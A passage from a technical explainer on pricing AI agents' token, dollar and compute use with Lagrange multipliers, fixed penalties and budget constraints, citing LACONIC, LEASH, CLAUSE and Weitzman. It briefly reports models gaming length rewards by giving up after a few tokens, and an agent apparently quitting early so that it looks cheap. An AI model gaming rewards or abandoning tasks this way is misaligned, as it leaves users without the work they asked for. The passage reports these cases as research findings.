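This cost is "clipped" because every response within the budget has an overrun of zero, so a 500-token answer and a 2,000-token answer have the same cost if B is 2,000. Because the overrun is divided by B, a response twice as long as the budget loses λ in reward.

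The price still follows the ordinary average, including the short responses:

λ ← λ + η × (mean length ÷ B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

The ceiling protects long correct answers. A correct answer that exceeds the budget scores 1 − λ(L − B) ÷ B, while a short wrong answer scores 0. The correct one stays ahead as long as λ is below B ÷ (L − B). This limit is tightest for the longest response that training allows, L_max, so the ceiling is

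Λ = B ÷ (L_max − B)

With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the multiplier's ceiling is 2,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1. At that ceiling, a correct 3,000-token answer scores 0.5, and a correct 4,000-token answer scores 0, the same as a short wrong answer. If the multiplier could rise to 2, the correct 4,000-token answer would score −1, and the model would score higher by giving a short wrong answer.

The next table shows how the multiplier changes from its starting value of 0 over six batches with invented lengths. The step size is 0.1, at least ten times the step sizes in the LACONIC experiments, to make the changes easy to see.

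| Batch | Mean length | Mean length ÷ B − 1 | New price | Score of a correct 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | +0.8 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3,200 | +0.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2,600 | +0.3 | 0.17 | 0.915 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 1,600 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.925 |
| 6 | 1,400 | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

If responses stay short, the multiplier eventually reaches zero and training continues on correctness alone. But the multiplier has less control than it appears to in the table, because LACONIC keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier above zero in groups where every answer is correct.

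### Results against fixed penalties

Liu and colleagues trained the small mathematics model DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cutoff at about 4,000. They compared it with models trained by other methods, averaging the results over four mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only, same cutoff | 48.4% | 3,484 |
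| Efficient-Reasoning, a fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| L1-Max, a target length in each request | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune, a cutoff that tightens in stages | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 |

Adjusting the multiplier during training cut length by 52% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Training on correctness alone already cut length by 33%, so the cutoff probably accounts for a good part of the saving. The accuracy loss was larger for Qwen3-8B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. It reached 52.2% accuracy with 1,096 tokens, compared with 55.0% and 2,042 tokens when trained on correctness alone.

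A cleaner comparison changes only how the penalty weight is set. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a fixed weight of 0.01, DeepScaleR used 2,897 tokens and scored 45.6%. Raising the fixed weight to 0.05 cut its use to 1,528 tokens but lowered accuracy to 41.5%. When the weight was adjusted during training, the model used 1,643 tokens and scored 47.1%, which is 5.6 points higher at nearly the same length. The comparison doesn't show whether the multiplier's final value would have worked as a fixed weight.

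### What clipping prevents and what it gives up

The standard Lagrangian uses the unclipped cost (L − B) ÷ B, which is negative for responses shorter than B, so the model earns a bonus for every token it saves. Suppose B is 550 and the multiplier is 0.3. A model that gives up after ten tokens earns a bonus of about 0.29. It then gets more reward on average by giving up on any problem that it has less than a 29% chance of solving in 550 tokens.

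Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-Math-1.5B with the unclipped cost and that budget. Accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and the average response shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, which makes sense because the multiplier falls when responses are far below the budget, whereas a fixed penalty would have stayed in place. Final accuracy was 37.2% both with and without clipping, and responses averaged 566 tokens with it and 576 without. Clipping mattered more for DeepScaleR with a budget of 1,500 tokens. The unclipped run also collapsed early and ended at 47.4% accuracy with 3,281 tokens, while the clipped run reached 48.3% with 2,119.

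Clipping has a drawback. An average budget lets the agent save on easy tasks and spend more on hard ones, but a clipped cost penalizes every long response, even when the average is fine. It also gives no credit for stopping early on a hopeless task. The LACONIC paper bounds the reward that this can lose. Training at the final price λ finds the policy with the highest value of reward minus λ times overrun, so the best policy under the original budget can't beat it on that measure. It follows that

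lost reward ≤ λ × (average overrun of the best policy)

If the final multiplier is 0.05 and the best policy's average overrun is 0.2, clipping lowers the success rate by at most 0.01, or one success per hundred attempts. There is no loss if the multiplier has fallen to zero.

In the worst case, the loss could be much larger, up to 0.5 when B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000. The best policy's average overrun can't exceed 0.5, which would require half the responses to have no tokens and half to have 4,000, and the highest possible price is 1. In general, the maximum overrun times the maximum price is B ÷ L_max. A guarantee of losing no more than half the available reward is of little use, so a designer should look at the final price instead. The result also assumes that each training step finds the exact best policy for the current price, which real training doesn't do.

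### Adaptive and constant penalties in LEASH

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same multiplier rule and clipped cost. They also trained versions with a constant multiplier. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1. LEASH then subtracts the penalty and raises any score below −1 to −1. Wrong answers therefore all score −1 whatever their length, so in effect the penalty applies only to correct ones.

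| Model and target length | Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 | None | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| | Constant price | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | Adjusted price | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 | None | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| | Constant price | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| | Adjusted price | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 | Constant price | 69.9% | 12,072 |
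| | Adjusted price | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adjusted multiplier did better than a constant one on both measures at the first two targets and made almost no difference at the third. Li and colleagues tried only one constant in each setting, the adjusted multiplier's starting value, so a better constant might have done as well.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, the multiplier rose until about step 150 and then declined, reaching nearly zero by step 450. Average length in training fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. The multiplier could not bring the length back up to the target. Once it is zero, the model will write more only if longer answers are more often correct.

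Both methods use one weight on cost for the whole batch. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead calculate new weights for each group of rollouts, giving more weight to rewards that conflict and less to redundant ones. Their video model used 13% to 39% fewer tokens, with accuracy close to that of hand-tuned weights. However, the method doesn't target a budget, and if success and cost are the only rewards, it always weights them equally.

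### A separate multiplier for each budget

A designer who sets separate budgets for money, time and computation needs a price for each:

training reward = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − λ₃C₃

Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent goes over that budget and falls when it stays under. If the bug-fixing agent is within its dollar budget but takes 14 minutes when its limit is 10, the multiplier on time rises and the multiplier on dollars falls. A single multiplier on time and dollars combined would make the agent economise on both.

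*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for three cooperating agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between people, films and other things. One agent selects the relevant part of the graph, another follows paths through it, and a third picks the evidence to show to a language model. The three budgets cover changes to the selected part of the graph, steps taken and tokens of evidence.

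On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the full system answered 87.3% correctly. With fixed penalty weights it answered 84.6%, took 6% longer and used 15% more links. With no penalties it answered 85.0%, took 8% longer and used 28% more links.

Compliance on individual questions was much weaker. In a test with tight limits, the agents met their budgets on 34% of questions, up from 11.7% without multipliers. Their average time cost was 0.738 against a budget of 0.7, but they exceeded the time budget on 57.7% of questions, which a limit on the average doesn't prevent. Zhao and colleagues also report multipliers of only about 0.004. With a multiplier that small, a time cost of 0.738 reduces the reward by about 0.003, so the multipliers alone probably don't explain the improvement.

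A multiplier can also enforce a limit on the share of rollouts that overspend. The designer sets the cost to 1 when a rollout exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise, so the average cost equals that share. If 18% overspend and the limit is 10%, the multiplier rises by η × 0.08. An agent that works under several stated budgets would need a separate multiplier for each.

### Setting the price with a feedback controller

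The ordinary update reacts slowly, because the price reflects all the overspending so far. Engineers have a standard remedy, the PID controller, which they use in devices such as thermostats. It sets the price from three terms:

λ = K_P × current overspend + K_I × accumulated overspend + K_D × latest change in overspend

The designer chooses the K constants. The accumulated term alone gives the ordinary multiplier. The current term makes the multiplier jump when spending is high and drop as soon as spending comes back down, and the last term responds to the trend in spending.

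Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a $2.00 budget and four batches cost an average of $4.00, $3.00, $2.20 and $1.80. With η = 0.01, the ordinary multiplier goes to 0.020, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.030. Adding a term proportional to the current batch's overspend, with K_P = 0.01, gives 0.040, 0.040, 0.034 and 0.028. The multiplier is then higher at the start and begins to fall one batch earlier.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained an agent to handle food-delivery complaints. The agent can offer a voucher to calm a customer, but they wanted it to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. They added the three terms to the previous multiplier instead of replacing it, which made the multiplier respond more strongly when the agent kept exceeding the limit.

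The 7-billion-parameter agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations when there was no penalty for doing so. A fixed penalty reduced this to 24.6%, well below the limit, and the ordinary multiplier reduced it to 34.5%. The controller came closest to the limit, at 30.8%, although the same agent gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations in an easier scenario. A 14-billion-parameter version stayed under the limit in both scenarios.

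Simulated customers rated their satisfaction at 2.74 out of 5 with the controller, 2.60 with no price and 2.52 with the fixed price. The voucher rates are better evidence for the controller than these ratings. An agent that can give vouchers freely should be able to please customers at least as well as a restricted one, so some of the difference between the controller and no price may be variation between training runs.

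### A compute price for long-running agents

Some models save computation on an agent's long history by attending to only a few thousand selected tokens. However, each layer must score the whole history again to select them, unless it reuses an earlier layer's selection. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) train a small controller to decide how many layers should make a fresh selection. In their main model, the choices are 3, 5, 9, 18 or 36 layers. The controller decides again at every model call and after every 512 generated tokens.

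Fresh selections help most right after something changes. In one bug repair, a test produced a new error message, and the controller went from 3 layers to 18 for the next call.

The controller's average budget is half the computation that fresh selections at every layer would need. Each decision gets credit for

final score − λ × (computation from this decision onwards)

Leaving out earlier computation makes sense because the current decision can't change it. This also suits agents that pay for tools, since a late decision shouldn't be penalized for an expensive search at the start. The program updates the multiplier more slowly than it updates the controller.

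Wang and colleagues save several versions during training, since the final one may not meet the budget, and measure the cost and success of each on a separate set of tasks. They deploy the version with the highest estimated success among those that meet the cost limit within a small tolerance. If none does, they use a fixed schedule.

On SWE-bench Verified, the learned controller solved 32.4% of bugs, compared with 27.0% for the best fixed schedule at a similar cost. Its cost was 0.524 of the maximum, over the nominal budget of 0.50 but within the tolerance of 0.53. With Gemma-3-4B-it and a shorter context limit, the cost stayed at 0.59 throughout training, and the validation check correctly rejected every learned version. Only five of that model's 34 layers could use the method, which left the controller little to adjust.

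The agent ran only about 5% to 11% faster overall than with fresh selections everywhere, partly because running tools took much of the time. The budget applied only to token selection, so the multiplier did not shorten the tool calls.

### When spending swings or misses the budget

Spending can swing because the multiplier adjusts late. In the six-batch example, the multiplier is at its highest just as the mean length reaches 2,000, so the length keeps falling well below the budget. In the training logs, spending and the multiplier then rise and fall, with the multiplier lagging behind. A smaller step size or a PID controller can reduce the swings. Saving and testing several versions also helps, because the last one may come from a bad point in the cycle.

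If the step size is too small, training may end before the agent complies. Suppose an agent overspends by $2.00 per task and changes its behaviour only when the price reaches 0.04. With η = 0.0001, the price takes 200 updates to rise that far from zero. If training ends too soon, the price will still be rising and spending will still be above the budget. The designer can train for longer, increase the step size or start from a higher price. The exact step size may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues varied theirs from 0.001 to 0.01, average length changed only from 2,055 to 2,123 tokens and accuracy stayed within a point.

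The price can also reach its ceiling while the agent still overspends. The ceiling formula can cause this when a few rollouts are extremely long. If the bug-fixing agent has a $2.00 budget and a hard stop at $50, the ceiling is 2 ÷ 48, or about 0.042. Thorough then scores 0.90 − 0.042 = 0.858, which still beats Standard's 0.80, so the agent keeps spending $4.00. Lowering the hard stop to $10 raises the ceiling to 0.25 and makes Standard the better choice. If the agent still overspends, the budget may be too small.

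An agent can also meet its budget in training and miss it on new tasks, as DeepScaleR did at all four budgets in the LACONIC experiments.

| Budget in training | Average tokens on tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1% |

Training stopped every response at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000, so the multiplier was never adjusted for the full length of the longest responses. The tests may also have contained harder problems. A designer who needs an average of 2,000 tokens in use should measure the gap between training and test lengths on separate tasks and train with a tighter budget, which in this case would be between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens.

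The most systematic evidence on these problems comes from simulated robots. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight safety tasks with two cost limits each. They tried 25 fixed prices per task, chose the best one for each limit, and compared it with an ordinary multiplier and a controller. They trained ten agents for every setting. Counting a miss whenever the average cost was above the limit gives the following results:

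| Price rule | Misses out of 16 | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 7 | 27% over |
| Ordinary multiplier | 4 | 11% over |
| Controller | 7 | 175% over |

The ordinary multiplier was the most reliable, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found with vouchers. This shows that a controller needs its own tuning, though it isn't strong evidence against controllers in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the controller and left out its trend term.

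Individual agents also differed widely from the average. On the Ant task with a limit of 400, the ordinary multiplier gave an average cost of 323 with a standard deviation of 163. An agent one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of 486, which breaks the limit. A developer who can do only one training run should therefore check the resulting agent's cost rather than rely on the method's average.

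The best multiplier varied between tasks and between cost limits on the same task. The choice of limit also mattered, because tightening it can reduce performance much more in some ranges than in others. In a task where a robot moves around a circle, reducing the allowed cost to about 20 hardly affected performance, but going lower reduced it sharply. The bug-fixing agent behaves similarly, since its last few dollars add much less to its success rate than its first few. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits, including some where the cost is easy to reduce and some where it isn't.

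## When a penalty and a constraint give the same agent

Training with a Lagrange multiplier turns a budget into a penalty rate, meaning a fixed penalty per unit of cost. If the budget limits average cost and the agent may choose at random between ways of working, some rate makes the best policy under the budget also a best policy under the penalty. A designer who knew that rate could almost do without the budget, but other policies can tie with this one at the same rate, and most of them miss the budget. The match also fails for per-task caps, and when costs change after the designer has fixed the rate.

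### The shadow price of a budget

Let V(B) be the highest success rate any policy can reach with an average cost of at most B. For the bug-fixing agent, V rises steeply at first and then flattens.

| Average budget | Best policy | Success rate | Extra success per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | Quick on half the bugs, nothing on the rest | 30% | 1.2 |
| $1.00 | Quick on half, Standard on half | 70% | 0.2 |
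| $2.00 | Standard on 80%, Thorough on 20% | 82% | 0.04 |
| $5.00 | Thorough on all | 90% | 0 |

The last column is the shadow price. With a budget of $2.00, an extra dollar per bug would let the agent use Thorough on another 40% of bugs and fix four more bugs in every hundred.

The shadow price is also the price that the penalty formulation needs. Draw a straight line with slope 0.04 through the point where the budget is $2.00 and success is 0.82. V never rises above this line, so a policy with success rate r and average cost c satisfies

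r ≤ V(c) ≤ 0.82 + 0.04(c − 2.00)

Rearranging gives r − 0.04c ≤ 0.74. The 20/80 mixture scores exactly 0.74, so no policy can score higher with a penalty of 0.04 per unit of cost. The same argument works at any budget if V is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the budget grows.

Going from a price to a budget works whatever the shape of V. Suppose an agent has the best possible score at some positive price and costs $1.50 on average. A policy that cost no more and succeeded more often would score higher, which is impossible, so the agent is also the best one for an average budget of $1.50.

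### Conditions for the equivalence

The original result covers processes with finitely many states and actions. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an essay by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, Altman's book shows how to rewrite such a problem as a linear programme whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any blend of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some third policy. The agent can therefore achieve the same blend of the two policies' average rewards and costs, which makes V concave.

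Mathematicians state the result in terms of a duality gap. For each price, compute

D(λ) = the maximum over all policies of E[R] − λ(E[C] − B)

D(λ) is never below V(B), since the best policy within the budget scores at least V(B). The duality gap is the difference between V(B) and the lowest value of D. With a $2.00 budget, D is 0.86 at λ = 0.02, 0.82 at λ = 0.04 and 0.85 at λ = 0.1. The lowest value, 0.82, equals V(B), so the gap is zero.

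Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the same result for continuous states and actions under two conditions. All rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). A bug-fixing agent with a hard stop on spending meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the budget exceeds the cost of the cheapest possible rollout.

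The room to spare also limits how high the right price can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, give a bound that for this agent becomes

λ ≤ (V(B) − success rate of a cheaper policy) ÷ (B − average cost of that policy)

Doing nothing gives a bound of 0.82 ÷ 2.00 = 0.41, and Standard gives 0.02 ÷ 0.50 = 0.04, which is exact. If the multiplier climbs to 0.6 during training with this budget, the agent probably hasn't learned to respond to the penalty, and raising the multiplier further is unlikely to help.

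These theorems assume the agent can use any policy, but a language model can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if a neural network can closely approximate every policy. Even then, training may fail to find the policies that the network can represent.

The gap can also return when the designer wants a guarantee against the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the agent has to plan for the least favourable value. The gap is zero if the range is a single value and positive otherwise. The same problem could arise for an agent that must stay within its budget no matter how unreliable its tools are.

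### Why no price produces the 20/80 mixture

At a penalty of 0.04 per dollar, Standard and Thorough both score 0.74, and so does every mixture of them. With a slightly lower penalty the agent spends $4.00 per bug, and with a slightly higher one it spends $1.50. A designer could therefore calculate the shadow price exactly, train with it as the penalty, and still get an agent that spends anywhere from $1.50 to $4.00 per bug.

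*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to find the best multipliers, add everything into one reward, and expect ordinary training to solve the constrained problem. This can fail because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not. The paper notes an exception for extreme limits, where one goal dominates. A budget of $4.00 or more is such a case for the bug-fixing agent, because it can afford to use Thorough on every bug.

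Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does. But if she responds by always playing rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. In training, the trainer is like Alice and the accountant who sets the price is like Bob. At a price of 0.04, every mixture of Standard and Thorough does equally well, but only the 20/80 mixture costs exactly $2.00, which leaves the accountant no reason to change the price.

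The problem is smaller in practice than the example suggests. With one constraint, as Szepesvári notes, there is a best policy that randomises in at most one state. Bugs also differ in how much they benefit from Thorough. Suppose that it adds between 0 and 20 percentage points to the chance of success, spread evenly across bugs, and that the agent can tell which bugs benefit most. At a price of 0.064, the extra $2.50 is worth spending only if it adds more than 16 points. This holds for 20% of bugs, so the agent spends $2.00 on average without randomising and fixes 83.6% of all bugs. A fixed price works badly when many tasks look identical to the agent, because its choice changes on all of them at once.

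When randomising is unavoidable, the surrounding software can do it by sending one bug in five to Thorough. Szepesvári warns that such policies are hard to justify to the people they affect. Two customers with the same bug would get different treatment for no reason either could find. But even checking whether a policy without randomness can meet a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

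In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) suggest keeping the penalty weights, or multipliers, adjustable after training. Their example is a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the rewards for the three regions guarantees this. They give the policy the current multipliers as an input, train it across many multiplier values, and keep updating the multipliers while the robot operates.

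For the bug-fixing agent, the software would raise the price after a run of expensive bugs and lower it after a run of cheap ones. The agent would then alternate between Standard and Thorough in roughly the right proportion. In the long run, such an agent meets its limit, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

η × (largest difference between one cost and the budget)² ÷ 2

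With η = 0.012 and costs within $2.00 of the budget, the loss is at most 0.024. DeepSeek's effort control is already close to a price given to the model as an input, so a company could adjust it this way to meet a monthly spending target.

Another option is to change the training algorithm so that the policy itself settles on the mixture. Szepesvári argues that the common approach, which Tessler and colleagues also use, is wrong to update the multiplier more slowly than the policy. In a small simulation, the policy kept jumping between its extremes with these speeds and settled only when the multiplier was faster. ReLOAD and the methods of Ding and colleagues are also designed to make the policy settle, but they do so by damping the swings.

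### A strategy that no price selects

A fifth way of working, Careful, fixes 82% of bugs at $2.50 each. It beats Standard only if the price is below 0.02, because it costs $1.00 more and its success rate is only two points higher. It beats Thorough only if the price is above 0.053, because it costs $1.50 less but its success rate is eight points lower. No price meets both conditions, so an agent with a price per dollar never chooses Careful.

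If each option always costs its average, a per-task cap of $3.00 selects Careful, because the cap rules out Thorough and Careful has the highest success rate of the remaining options. An average budget of $2.50 does not select Careful, because using Standard on 60% of bugs and Thorough on 40% also averages $2.50 and fixes more bugs (84%). The mismatch therefore comes from the cap. Careful lies below the straight line between Standard and Thorough, which the agent could reach by mixing the two if the cap did not rule out Thorough.

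Economists have found the same problem with market prices. Martin Weitzman notes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that without the usual assumptions about curvature, there may be no price that leads producers to a particular level of output.

Careful is a strange choice, though, because compared with Standard it costs $50 for each additional repaired bug, while Thorough costs $25. Someone willing to pay $50 for a repair would do better with Thorough. The cap makes sense only if spending $4.00 on one bug is impossible or does some harm beyond the $4.00.

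### What happens when costs double

A penalty and a constraint that give the same agent at current costs can give different agents when costs change. With a penalty of 0.15 per dollar, the bug-fixing agent uses Standard on every bug, and it does the same under an average budget of $1.50. Suppose all costs then double and the agent adapts to them.

| Rule | Policy after costs double | Average cost | Success rate |
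|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.15 | Quick on all bugs | $1.00 | 60% |
| Average budget of $1.50 | Quick on 75%, Standard on 25% | $1.50 | 65% |

Under the price, the agent spends a third less even though everything has become more expensive, while under the budget it spends the same as before and keeps more of its success rate. Which is better depends on the value of a repair. The budget's five extra repairs per hundred bugs cost $50 in total, or $10 each, which is more than the $6.67 that a price of 0.15 implies a repair is worth. A company that values a repair at $15 would prefer the budget to this price, but it would do even better with a price of 1/15, at which the agent would keep using Standard.

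Weitzman analysed this choice for a regulator who has to set either a price or a quantity before knowing what it will cost firms to comply. If the regulator knows everything, the two are equivalent. Under uncertainty, he approximates the expected advantage of a price over a quantity as

Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

In the case of pollution, σ² is the variance of the unexpected part of the marginal cost of cleaning up, c is how fast that marginal cost rises as firms clean up more, and b is how fast the marginal benefit falls. With c = 2, Δ is +σ²/4 if b is 0 and −σ²/4 if b is 4. So a price is better when the marginal benefit is nearly constant, and a quantity is better when it changes sharply. Uncertainty about the benefits does not affect Δ, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs.

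For an AI agent, spending plays the part of pollution, and "cleaning up" means saving money by completing fewer repairs. To a large company, each dollar saved is worth about a dollar no matter how many it has already saved, so b is close to zero and the formula favours a price. For a team with a prepaid account, the dollar that empties the account matters more than the others, because it also stops everyone else's work. Weitzman's example of this second kind of case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering airlines a price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few would be a disaster.

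The formula assumes smooth curves, but the bug-fixing agent's options form straight lines that meet at corners. Weitzman warns that prices control quantities very poorly along straight lines, which fits the jump from $1.50 to $4.00 around a price of 0.04. At a corner, the penalty and the constraint give the same result, since any price from 0.04 to 0.2 leaves the agent on Standard. The jump does real damage only if spending the extra $2.50 per bug hurts the company by more than $2.50.

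He also rejects the idea that one of the two is generally easier to set, because finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. This weakens OpenAI's argument that people find outcomes easier to name than trade-offs. A person can name a budget without much thought, but to know whether it is a good one, they need to know what the agent could do with more.

Designers can combine a penalty with a constraint. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, points out that a price combined with limits on quantity is better than a pure price or a pure quantity, since both are special cases of the combination. A penalty of 0.1 per dollar with a $10 cap on each bug would give an agent a reason to save money on ordinary bugs and protect its user from very high spending on any one bug.

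### Charging for the overrun instead of the dollars

A penalty can reproduce limits on individual rollouts if it applies to the event of overspending. The reward becomes

R − Λ × (1 if C > B, otherwise 0)

where Λ is a fixed charge for going over budget by any amount. With a $3.00 limit, Thorough now scores 0.90 − Λ and Careful still scores 0.82, so any charge above 0.08 selects the strategy that no price per dollar could.

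A limit on how often the agent overspends is an average budget for overruns, so the earlier equivalence applies, with Λ as the shadow price of an overrun. To derive the charge for each stated budget, Lamb and colleagues divide that budget's multiplier by the probability of drawing the budget in training, so that a rarely drawn budget still gets its full weight.

The earlier problem with ties also arises here. With the original four options and a $2.00 limit, Standard and Thorough tie at Λ = 0.10. The agent overspends on every bug when the charge is below 0.10 and on none when it is above, so no fixed charge gives an overspend rate of exactly 10%.

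When a limit applies to each individual rollout, the agent has to see how much of its budget remains. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and proves what different penalties achieve.

| Penalty on a rollout that exceeds the budget | Equivalent constraint |
|---|---|
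| A fixed charge | A limit on the share of rollouts that overspend |
| A charge proportional to the excess | A limit on the average excess |
| An infinite charge | A hard cap on every rollout |

The designer chooses the charge and then finds out which limit it corresponds to. A simple argument shows how high that limit can be. Always staying within the cap is one possible policy, so the best policy under the charge must score at least as well. It follows that

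overspend rate ≤ (best success with no limit − best success under a hard cap) ÷ Λ

For the bug-fixing agent with a $2.00 limit, the difference is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A charge of 1 therefore guarantees an overspend rate of at most 10%. By the same calculation, guaranteeing at most 5% requires a charge of 2. Lamb and colleagues cap one of their learned charges at 1 so that a success over budget never scores lower than a failure within budget. They acknowledge that the cap removes the guarantee of reaching the target rate.

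### Whether a constraint is just a very large penalty

For a hard cap, this common claim is roughly right. A penalty of 0.11 keeps the bug-fixing agent below $2.00 on every bug. Rarer overruns require larger penalties, which is why Jiang and colleagues' theorem for hard caps uses an infinite one. For example, if an extra check raises the success rate by one percentage point but causes overspending on one bug in 200, the agent will keep running it until the penalty exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.005 = 2.

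The claim is wrong for an average budget. The correct penalty for a $2.00 average is small, at 0.04 per dollar. A very large penalty per dollar makes the agent skip every bug, since that is the only way to spend nothing.

A very large penalty on each overrun keeps the average within budget, but the agent performs much worse than the average budget allows. In the earlier example, where one Standard attempt in five costs $3.50, the penalty makes the agent stop those attempts at $2.00 and fix 64% of bugs, while a $2.00 average budget would let it fix 82%. Jiang and colleagues likewise prove only that a large enough penalty produces a policy within the average budget, not that it produces the best such policy.

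There is a large penalty that does reproduce the average budget:

E[R] − K × max(0, E[C] − B)

Any K above 0.04 makes the 20/80 mixture the unique best policy for the bug-fixing agent. However, the penalty depends on the average cost over all tasks, so one rollout isn't enough to calculate it. A $4.00 repair adds to the penalty only if the other repairs aren't cheap enough to offset it.

### What this means for the reward hypothesis

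Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that this difficulty is general. They study goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state, including constrained problems, and find that no fixed reward for states and actions can express them. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the solution as a single reward that changes over time, which a moving multiplier provides.

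Szepesvári uses a tiny example to argue that constraints limit the reward hypothesis. An agent starts on the left or the right and takes one action. On the right, it earns one point of reward and one point on a second score, which must average at least zero. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, gaining a point of reward and losing a point on the second score. Ding and colleagues work out the case where the agent starts on the left three times in four. The best policy that meets the constraint then stays on two out of three left starts and earns 0.5 on average, twice as much as always staying. If the designer instead adds the second score to the reward, no weighting gives that policy a higher total than both always staying and always moving.

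Szepesvári concludes that combining rewards is not enough for problems with constraints, although single-reward methods remain useful inside a larger procedure that adjusts the weights. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues instead set out the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Maximising an expected value requires never preferring a random mixture to both of the options in it. An average budget violates this requirement because it ranks the 20/80 mixture above Standard and rules out Thorough.

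A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the company wants profit and uses the budget only to manage its spending. If a repair is worth $25, the company has no reason to prefer the mixture to either option, and a price of 0.04 describes its goal completely. That reply seems right for most companies, but it is less convincing for a charity whose grant pays at most $2.00 per bug on average, because keeping to that limit is part of what the charity agreed to do.

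## Testing whether the agent spends well

A cost penalty and a cost constraint are equivalent for the best possible policy, but training may never reach that policy. Whichever formulation a designer uses, they need to run the trained agent on new tasks and measure how it spends.

### What to measure

Suppose a tester tries the bug-fixing agent's four options with a budget of $2.00 per bug and lets every attempt finish. As in an earlier example, Standard costs $1.00 on 80% of bugs and $3.50 on the other 20%, and succeeds equally often on both groups. Each of the other options costs its average on every bug.

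| Option | Success | Success within budget | Compliance | Average overrun | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Quick | 60% | 60% | 100% | – | $0.83 |
| Standard | 80% | 64% | 80% | 75% | $1.88 |
| Thorough | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $4.44 |

Success within budget counts only the bugs fixed for $2.00 or less. Compliance is the share of attempts that end within $2.00, whether or not they fix the bug. The average overrun is the mean excess among attempts that overspend, as a percentage of the budget. Cost per success is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of bugs fixed.

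Any one of these measures can make a bad choice look good. An agent that does nothing always stays within its budget. Quick has the lowest cost per success, but a company that values a repair at $10 does better with Standard, which gets each additional repair for $5. If the average overrun includes only the bugs that went over budget, it is larger for an agent that spends twice its budget on one bug in a thousand than for one that goes 10% over on every bug.

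As in training, a cutoff would keep every option within budget, so the tester has to measure compliance without one. Cutoffs can also be inexact. In *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for chip-design agents, the software checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can overshoot it. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick met none of its eight objectives and had a median cost close to zero, which suggests that it gave up early, although it would look thrifty in a table of costs alone.

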